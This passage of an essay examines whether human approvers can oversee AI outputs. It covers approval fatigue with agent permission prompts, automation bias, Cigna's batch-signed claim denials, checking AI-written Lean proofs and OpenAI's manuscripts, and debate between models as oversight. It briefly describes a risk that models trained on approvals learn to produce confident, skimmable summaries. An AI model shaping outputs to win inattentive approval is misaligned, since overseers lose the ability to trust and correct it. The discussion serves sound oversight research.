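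The risks differ as well. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they decide whether to approve an agent's requests. Participants said their decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. A user who reads a plan closely but quickly approves a request to list some files may be sensibly saving his attention for what matters. These are self-reports, however, and the paper cites an eye-tracking study in which reviewers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

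The rival explanation with the best evidence is how often people are asked for approval. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, and plans are presumably much rarer. People find the prompts so tiresome that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the tester study, far fewer people caught a dangerous command after 50 prompts than after five, though it was no harder to understand and no less risky. Unless the group that saw it later was different to begin with, repetition must explain much of that drop. Repetition can't explain why even fresh testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. Poor understanding might explain that, but Anthropic had chosen commands whose danger was supposed to be clear.

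Another experiment counts somewhat against the idea that people do better when they can decide in terms they understand. According to Salerno and colleagues, Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. People presumably understand policies they have written, but those policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent requested approval.

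Understanding probably matters when a prompt doesn't make clear what a command will do. To measure how much, researchers could put the same mistake, such as deleting customer records that the user wants to keep, into a plan for some people and a command for others. Everyone would first approve the same number of items. If the people who saw the plan caught the mistake more often, without refusing more of the sound items, understanding would be the most likely reason.

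### What the sceptics argue

Green thinks policies on human oversight require something most people can't do. Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when available evidence suggests it is wrong. Researchers also use the term for failing to act because the system gave no warning. The benefits officer would show the first kind if she had the brother's lease in front of her and stopped the payments anyway. She would show the second if she noticed something odd about another family's file and did nothing because the software hadn't flagged it.

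Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The problem also occurs outside laboratories. Police officers in London using live face recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

Telling people to disagree more often doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to disagree in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. Some European guidance nevertheless treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the system too often. An officer could satisfy this rule by refusing a few files at random, which would make *d* equal to *r*.

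Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting algorithms because they predict better than staff, then asking the same staff to find the bad predictions. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ran into a similar contradiction in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence on the ground that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if scores may not change any sentence, courts have no reason to use them.

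The argument about prediction is weaker where the approver has evidence that the system lacks, such as the brother's lease. Most of Green's evidence also predates current language models, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how much oversight could improve with better design. He considers it promising to have people record their own decision before they see the system's.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails. She studied several well-known accidents and their news coverage, and found that people may assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over the system's behaviour. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, a professional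 community of ethnographers.

Green describes an arrest that fits this pattern. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, not the software, and said the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective seems to have deserved some blame, because he could have investigated properly. The chief deserved at least as much, because he had given his staff a tool with that record.

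Elish's cases can't show how often this happens, because she chose accidents that were already notorious. They do show why an organisation might want approvers even if they catch very few errors, since a signature still makes a named person responsible for the decision.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because of approval fatigue. They also think people who supervise a system for months lose the skills they need to supervise it, because they no longer practise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which is that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases when it fails.

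Mitchell and colleagues worry that training could make this worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an output was good. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, the next version of the system may learn to write more such summaries. This could happen without anyone intending it if users approve outputs without checking them carefully, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done.

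The evidence for fatigue within a session is better than the evidence for lasting damage. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite for the latter is self-reports and early findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite unlike approving an agent's actions. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people results to evaluate, they argue, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time. Both points are reasonable, but only studies that follow approvers for months or years could show whether their skills decline.

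### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Cigna, a large American health insurer, provides the best-documented case of approval at high volume. In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary, and one of its medical directors signed the denial letter. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

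The doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which is much simpler than a language model. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments that it accepted for particular conditions, and software flagged any claim in which the two didn't match. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of review in total.

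If the doctors signed everything in each batch, they caught no wrong denials, and their signatures carried no information about whether a denial was correct. The accuracy of the denials then depended entirely on the list. The executive who developed the system said that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that checking each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Somebody with medical knowledge may well have put a lot of thought into the list, but no list can take account of facts that are only in a patient's file.

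Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. When it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. Cigna called the news report "biased and incomplete" and said that PxDx speeds up payment for certain routine screenings. It also denied that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that the company has since said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

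Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Some of their health plans required a medical director to determine whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they used the system. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, holding that the plans' plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). This part of the case doesn't depend on how many denials were wrong, because even a medically correct denial could break a promise that a doctor would make the decision.

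Judge Drozd was deciding only whether the plaintiffs' allegations could go forward, not whether they were true. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also shows how hard it can be for patients to find out what decided their insurance claims. Six people sued over PxDx, but a Cigna medical officer gave evidence that the system hadn't reviewed the insurance claims of three of them. Those three had no evidence to the contrary, so they couldn't pursue the complaints about PxDx. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking federal benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

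By August 2026, only two of the named plaintiffs in the California case remained and the trial was scheduled for November 2027, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing by both sides. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

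### Reviews that caught mistakes

Van Terheyden had to appeal twice before a reviewer caught the error. He first appealed to Cigna, where a second doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though it is hard to see how anyone could document a first deficiency without a test. He then used his right to an external review. A doctor who didn't work for Cigna read his medical record and concluded that the test was necessary, and Cigna paid.

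The outside doctor had the patient's record, had only one case to decide, and didn't work for the company that would have to pay. One success doesn't show how often outside reviewers catch errors, since a reviewer who overturned every denial would also have got this case right. But it suggests that a second review isn't enough if the second reviewer repeats the first one's reasoning.

Green, who is generally pessimistic, cites a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues which found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the mistakes made by the county's risk-scoring tool. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the risk without relying on the score.

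The most impressive recent results come from breast-cancer screening. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support (Hernström et al., 2025). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. With AI support, radiologists detected 29% more cancers without a significant increase in false alarms, and they had 44% fewer readings to do.

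The trial compared the whole arrangement with the old one, so it doesn't show how often radiologists corrected the software, and some of the gain surely came from the software pointing out cancers they would have missed. But it does show that people can work well with AI when they are looking for something rare, since screening finds only about five or six cancers in every thousand women. Radiologists can see the image themselves, they have trained for years to read it, and looking for cancer is their main job, not an interruption to it. The arrangement also reserves the second radiologist for the women most likely to need one.

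Other studies suggest that the reviewer's own skill matters. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks where the AI outperformed the people, and in other tasks the combination did better than either alone. This fits Green's argument. It also means that an approver who was useful two years ago may add nothing, or do harm, once the system outperforms her, unless she has information that it lacks.

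The benefits officer handles forty files a day and has no lease on her screen, so her situation is closer to that of Cigna's doctors than to that of the radiologists. But she has far more than their 1.2 seconds for each file. If she looked up only the few files in which the decision depends entirely on an address record, she would be working more like the doctor who read van Terheyden's record.

### What would settle the dispute

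Sceptics and defenders of human approval can agree that many approvers catch very few errors. They disagree about whether the main cause is human psychology or the conditions in which organisations make approvers work. When approvers see fewer items, have independent evidence and get enough time, catch rates should rise a lot if conditions are the main cause and stay low if psychology is.

Agencies could find out whether approvers catch errors by planting known errors in ordinary work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. The welfare agency might put wrong recommendations on closed files whose correct outcome it knows and slip them into the queue, with a safeguard so that approving one doesn't affect a real family. It would place them at random and vary how many files each officer handles and what evidence she sees on her screen. It would also have to plant files with sound recommendations,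 to measure *r*. Someone with no stake in the software should run the study.

The agency would learn more about the office as a whole than about any one officer. At forty files a day, an officer handles about 8,800 a year. If one in a hundred contained a planted error and she caught half of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 60%. Planting more errors would make the estimate more precise but again risk making her unusually alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure rather than at the job. An officer who worked out what the planted files looked like could score highly while missing real errors.

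To test whether oversight makes officers worse at catching errors over time, the agency would have to continue the experiment for a year or more. It could have some officers decide a few files each week without the software and have others use it for every file. If both groups began with the same catch rate and only the second group's fell, that would be good evidence that approving the software's work had weakened those officers' ability to check it.

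## Can an output be checked without being understood?

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 1,022,117 is 1,009 times 1,013. Finding the two factors takes longer, because no whole number between 1 and 1,009 divides 1,022,117, but the person checking doesn't need to know how anyone found them. They could have come from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess, and the multiplication would still be correct even if the source had been wrong about the last hundred numbers.

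For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. An approver who can check an output can approve it without trusting its source or understanding how it was produced. She only has to understand what the output claims and how to carry out the check.

### How much a check is worth

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a language model about a claim without seeing how the model produced it. They count a passed check as evidence only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim would pass, whatever the model says. Reading a good explanation isn't a check in this sense, because wrong outputs can come with good explanations too.

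One of their examples, Freivalds' test, applies when a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and see whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

which takes about three million. If *C* is right, the two sides always match. If *C* is wrong anywhere, they differ at least half the time, so a wrong table has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests with fresh random columns.

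A conference schedule is harder to check. Suppose it has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and it breaks only one. The organiser has to check 95 requirements, picked at random, to have a 95% chance of finding the mistake, which is almost as much work as checking them all. The benefits officer's paragraph of reasons is more like the schedule than the tables. She could confirm both incomes, the household size and the limit, and still miss the one false claim.

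More checking can also lead people to reject true claims, because they make mistakes when they check. Suppose the officer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and rejects the claim whenever she makes a mistake. A true claim would then pass ten checks only about 82% of the time.

### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have argued for fifty years about whether a proof that nobody can follow is good enough. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that relied on a computer. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions, and the computer checked that it could contain none of them. Nobody could do all the calculations by hand, and every known proof of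 the theorem still needs a computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it. He accepted that people knew the theorem was true, but thought their knowledge depended on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results, which people learn from experience. On his view, mathematicians knew the theorem much as physicists know the result of an experiment.

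Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer can be more like relying on another mind. A mathematician halfway through a long proof may remember proving a lemma (a smaller result that the proof uses) the day before. She doesn't test her memory first or add a premise about its reliability to her proof. Burge holds that she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. A review of his essay collection *Cognition through Understanding* explains that he distinguishes this entitlement from justification, which requires a person to be able to cite reasons for her belief. If a computer carries out mathematical reasoning, mathematicians can be entitled to rely on that reasoning without first arguing that the computer is reliable.

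Burge's reply works for Appel and Haken's program, because they knew what procedure it followed and could in principle have said what it was doing at any moment. Nobody can do the same for a language model. Some philosophers who accept Burge's argument therefore deny that it covers a language model's bare claim to have proved something, but they think it does cover an ordinary program that checks every step of the model's proof. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter how the model found it, just as it doesn't matter who found the factors of 1,022,117.

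Another, more ordinary worry was that Appel and Haken's program might contain a mistake. In 2005 Georges Gonthier largely removed this worry by producing a version of the proof that another program, now called Rocq, could check in full. People then had to trust a general-purpose checker that many others had used, instead of a program written for one theorem. But Gonthier's work didn't answer Tymoczko, because people still couldn't survey the cases themselves.

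### What a proof assistant checks

Rocq is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Human referees can't always check a whole proof themselves. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* gives the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the tightest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees couldn't certify all of it, so Hales began looking for a way to have a computer check it.

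Lean is the proof assistant most mathematicians now use with AI. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

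Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody's Lean file mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is very short, because every even number is 1 plus the number before it, and both of those are odd. Lean would be right to accept this proof, but the result wouldn't be about primes. Real mistakes are harder to see. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician may mean something else. A file can also assume a claim that it was supposed to prove, so readers need to check its list of assumptions.

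Somebody therefore has to understand the statement and every definition it depends on, which may be a much smaller job than understanding the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, plus the definitions behind them. According to Hindustan Times, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

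### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has tested how well mathematicians can cope with large numbers of AI-written proofs. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and on 6 October 2026 published the results it considered significant as 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

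Within a day of their release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean is good at catching sign errors in proofs, provided that the Lean version follows the manuscript. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that nobody has put into Lean.

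Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, have been corrected or withdrawn. This is weak evidence of the true error rate, because mathematicians can't have examined most of the rest closely in so short a time. The independent panel that OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings.

Mathematicians disagree about how readable the manuscripts are. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a Monash University mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

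People can sometimes come to understand an AI's proof, but it takes time. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found in September. The October release included a proof of the same conjecture. Kogler posted his own paper four hours later and says it is much better. If each of the 719 remaining manuscripts took two experts ten days, one pair working every day would need nearly twenty years.

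### When the checked proof isn't the one people read

A Lean proof is less reassuring if it differs from the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper claiming to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of flowing fluids, together with Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that the code often assumes stricter limits on how fast certain functions can change than the paper does. In Lemma 8.6, for example, OpenAI's paper claims more than the code proves. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

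Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, once people have confirmed that its final statement is right. But someone who reads the paper to understand the proof is studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

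*Unit* (2026), which describes a new checker for formal proofs, accepts that no computation can guarantee in general that a formal proof matches the written one. It proposes showing people which lemmas and definitions the formal proof uses at each point, so that they can compare these with a detailed written proof.

Outsiders can't check a proof that a company keeps to itself. In October OpenAI said its model had shown that Yang–Mills theory, which is used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It has given the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists but hasn't published it, so everybody else has to rely on the company and the committee. For an earlier set of results, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it took responsibility for the correctness of proofs its model had generated. Readers can hold the company to account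 for those proofs, but they could also examine them for themselves.

### What is missing from a proof that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that even if the Riemann proof is correct and its formal statement is right, it still isn't a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. They point out that mathematicians' own proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians evidently value these proofs for something other than perfect rigour.

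This is a stronger claim than Tymoczko's, since he was mainly concerned with what kind of knowledge an unsurveyable proof provides. It partly depends on how one uses the word "proof", but something is lost however the word is used. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expected it to contain ideas they could use elsewhere, 17 million lines of unread code don't yet give them those ideas. More than twenty Fields Medal winners have signed a statement expressing concern about solutions detached from human understanding, and over 8,000 other people have since supported it.

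Whether an approver can rely on a check without understanding the output depends on the decision. An engineer who needs a formula to be correct can approve its use if the proof has been checked. An editor who publishes proofs so that readers can learn from them has good reason to reject one that nobody can read, even if she is certain it is correct.

### Programs, treatments and benefits

Lean works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want proved. Most outputs have no specification that precise. The table compares four kinds of output.

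| Output | Specification | What a check can establish | What somebody still has to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | The theorem, in a formal language | The theorem follows from the axioms | A mathematician: the statement and its definitions |
| Code that passes tests | The requirements, of which the tests cover a part | The program works on the tested inputs | A programmer: what users need and what the tests leave out |
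| A medical recommendation | Guidelines and safety limits, but no full account of the right treatment | The dose is safe and the drug works for most similar patients | The doctor: this patient's condition. The patient: what he is agreeing to |
| A benefits decision | The income rules | The rules support a stop if the recorded facts are true | The officer: what the rules require and whether the records show it |

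Tests are weaker than proofs because they only sample a program's behaviour, and because they can omit an obvious requirement. If a test only requires a sorting program to return numbers in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. A programmer can approve code without following every line, but only if she understands the task well enough to notice that the test should also check that no numbers are missing.

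A doctor can check that a recommended drug won't interact with the patient's other medicines. But she has nothing like a formal theorem that specifies the right treatment for this patient. If he recovers, he might have recovered without the drug. And if the drug offers a few more months of life but causes severe side effects, there may be no fact that settles whether he should take it. Zhang and colleagues' method excludes statements without a definite truth value, which rules out many of the questions a doctor has to help a patient answer.

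The family's case is closer to mathematics than the medical one. An agency could write its income rule in a formal language, and an ordinary program could then confirm that each recommendation follows from the rule and the file, without anybody having to trust the AI system. This would catch arithmetic mistakes and misapplied rules. But the program would take the file's facts as given, so it would approve the stop if the file listed the mother's brother as living with the family. It also wouldn't have prevented Robodebt, where the rule was wrong. Somebody who understands welfare law still has to check the rule, and somebody has to check the facts in the file, such as where the brother lives.

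### Debate before a less expert judge

When an approver has no simple check, a second AI system might help her find one. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less expert judge decide between them. The judge doesn't have to examine everything, because each side has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument. The proposal assumes that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. In an early experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59% of digits when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

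Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't see the story, but they could see quotations that a program had matched against the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

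The debate gave these judges evidence they were missing. In later experiments, debate helped less, or not at all, when the judge could already see everything relevant. In a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight, debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the overseen system got stronger.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest when debate does help in such cases. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judges did better with a critic in three of five pairings of models, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge,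 and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony to summarise. Five pairings aren't many, and the more capable models were also the ones that benefited. But the difference makes sense, because a critic might give an input on which the program fails, and a judge who works through that input no longer has to trust the critic.

A single critique was about as useful as a debate. That would be convenient for an agency, because a critique is much quicker to read.

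People seem to benefit from debate too, but less. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had members of the public choose between two statements about a technical subject, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for a right or wrong answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

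The reported percentages imply that there were only 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could be chance. The debate group's 57.6% also isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, and combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. But an agency that approved decisions with that accuracy would wrong many families.

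### A sounder verdict or a better understanding

Carro and colleagues also tested something close to whether judges understand more after a debate. They gave another group a debate on one question and then asked a different question about the same subject. Someone who had read about American policy on supersonic airliners, for instance, might be asked whether a later accident involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues note that this nearly equals the score on the original questions and infer that the benefit carries over. But with so few people, the true scores could differ by more than ten points in either direction.

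Even a clear success would have shown only part of what Hills means by "understanding why". A reader who learns from the debate that supersonic airliners existed can use that one fact to answer several related questions, but she may still not know why airlines stopped flying them.

A judge probably gains more understanding from rejecting an answer than from accepting one. If the critic shows her an input on which a program fails, she can see for herself why the program is wrong. If a capable critic looks for a mistake and finds none, she has better grounds for her verdict, but she may know no more about how the program works.

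The benefits officer could use a critic in the same way. If it pointed out how weak the evidence for the brother's address was, she could confirm this from the file and would then understand why she shouldn't stop the payments yet. But a debate between two systems wouldn't produce his lease, so she would still have to ask the family.

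## What an approver must know, be able to do and intend

To ask the family about the lease, the benefits officer has to know that it matters, have a way of asking, be alert enough to think of it and care about the answer. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions along these lines. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has all of the following:

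- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she could do about it.
- Causal power: she can do something that would make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

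Each condition comes in degrees, and one job may require more than another. The first three are roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, and Sterz and colleagues conclude that being effective means being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If so, an agency that keeps the lease off the officer's screen makes her both less effective and less blameworthy.

Read literally, the definition would clear an officer of responsibility if she never opened her files, because she wouldn't know enough to judge them, or if she came to work drunk, because she would lack self-control. Most people would still blame her for the earlier choice to drink or not to open the files.

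The four conditions were written for overseers, but an approver also needs authority. The trainee's approval would have been void even if he had met all four, because his delegated powers had lapsed.

### Knowing enough to refuse

The officer needs only enough knowledge to do her job. With this file, she would need to know that the brother's wages count only if he lives with the family, that the software infers whether he does from where he gets his post, and how often it is wrong about such files. She would also need to know that a letter to the family could settle where he lives.

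This condition can fail if evidence is missing, but also if the officer sees the system's recommendation before the evidence. Sterz and colleagues point out that a system's output can anchor people, so they notice whatever agrees with it. If the officer has just read "second earner since March", she may take a passing mention of "my brother's things" in the mother's last letter as confirmation. The agency could hide the recommendation until she has recorded her own view. This would take longer, and people seem to like systems less when they have to think first.

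The agency could also use a tool to filter out the files that are plainly in order, which would give her more time for the rest. This only works if the tool can recognise those files. The family's file looks routine, so the tool might filter it out.

### A refusal that has an effect

The reject button gives the officer causal power only if the payments continue when she presses it. Suppose the software puts each rejected file back in the queue the next morning until somebody approves it. If each officer had a 50% chance of rejecting the family's file, the family would have only about a 3% chance of still receiving payments after five reviews. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options. Their examples are stop buttons that don't work and workplaces that ignore what the human does.

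She may also need options besides approve and reject. If she suspects that the brother lives elsewhere but can't yet show it, she needs to be able to hold the file while she asks. Unless she can report the fault to someone who can fix it, the software may flag the same family again next month.

An approver can lose her causal power if she has too little time, for example only a moment to override an output. Time pressure is the only factor on Sterz and colleagues' list that they expect to weaken causal power, and they expect it to harm epistemic access as well.

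### Attention and motive

Self-control here means more than willpower. Someone whose job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander lacks it, and oversight fails even though nobody is lazy. This may be why catch rates fell among Claude Code's testers after 50 prompts. Exhaustion has a similar effect.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked four groups of three people with a background in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer that the AI was bad at grading, or to focus on borderline marks. Twelve people's preferences don't show which approach catches more errors, but an officer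 with forty files may also do better to concentrate on the few that depend on an address record.

The officer lacks fitting intentions when her job gives her reasons to want something else. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker. The officer would have a similar conflict if the agency judged her by how much money her decisions saved.

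An officer who expects to explain her decisions may prepare better. But if she has to write a report only when she rejects a recommendation, approving becomes the easier choice. An agency can't see her intentions directly, but it can ask for the same short note whether she approves or rejects.

### Why an approver isn't automatically an overseer

Baum and Laux argued in March 2026 that an officer who has to press a button for every file isn't overseeing the software merely by doing so. They compare an approver to a gate, which every decision has to pass through, and an overseer to a switch, which can redirect a process that would otherwise run without it.

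Their argument has two parts:

1. An overseer stands outside the process she watches. An officer whose click is a necessary step is inside it, and works as one of its components.
2. An overseer must also be systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, and be in a position to do so, in order to reduce risks substantially. Having to click doesn't prepare anybody for this.

The second part is convincing, and it would apply equally to someone who had a veto but never looked at the files. The first part is less convincing as an account of what protects the family, because an officer who reads the file carefully and refuses prevents the wrongful stop just as an overseer would. Baum and Laux can accept this, since they allow one person to hold both roles, but they warn that someone who has to keep a process moving may lose the distance she needs to criticise it.

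The difference between a gate and a switch does matter when nobody is paying attention. If the officer falls ill, a gate protects the family because the stop can't go ahead without her approval, whereas a switch lets it go ahead unless she vetoes it. The gate no longer protects them if she is at her desk with a quota to meet, because she then clicks "approve" without paying attention.

Overseers also don't have to work file by file. Baum and Laux distinguish between overseers who watch and can intervene immediately, those who review past decisions and change how the system handles later ones, and those who set limits in advance. In the agency, an auditor might review the month's stops and find that too many involved relatives' post. A manager might then rule that an address record alone can't justify a stop. That rule could protect more families than having another officer read files, although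 it would come too late for those affected last month.

Baum and Laux suggest adding such people when only the approver can oversee individual decisions. They also suggest showing her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The comparison could help an officer who has worked with the software for years, because she may have learned to assess households the way it does. Their test is whether she could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. If she couldn't, even her sincere agreement is a poor check on the software.

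### What people feel responsible for

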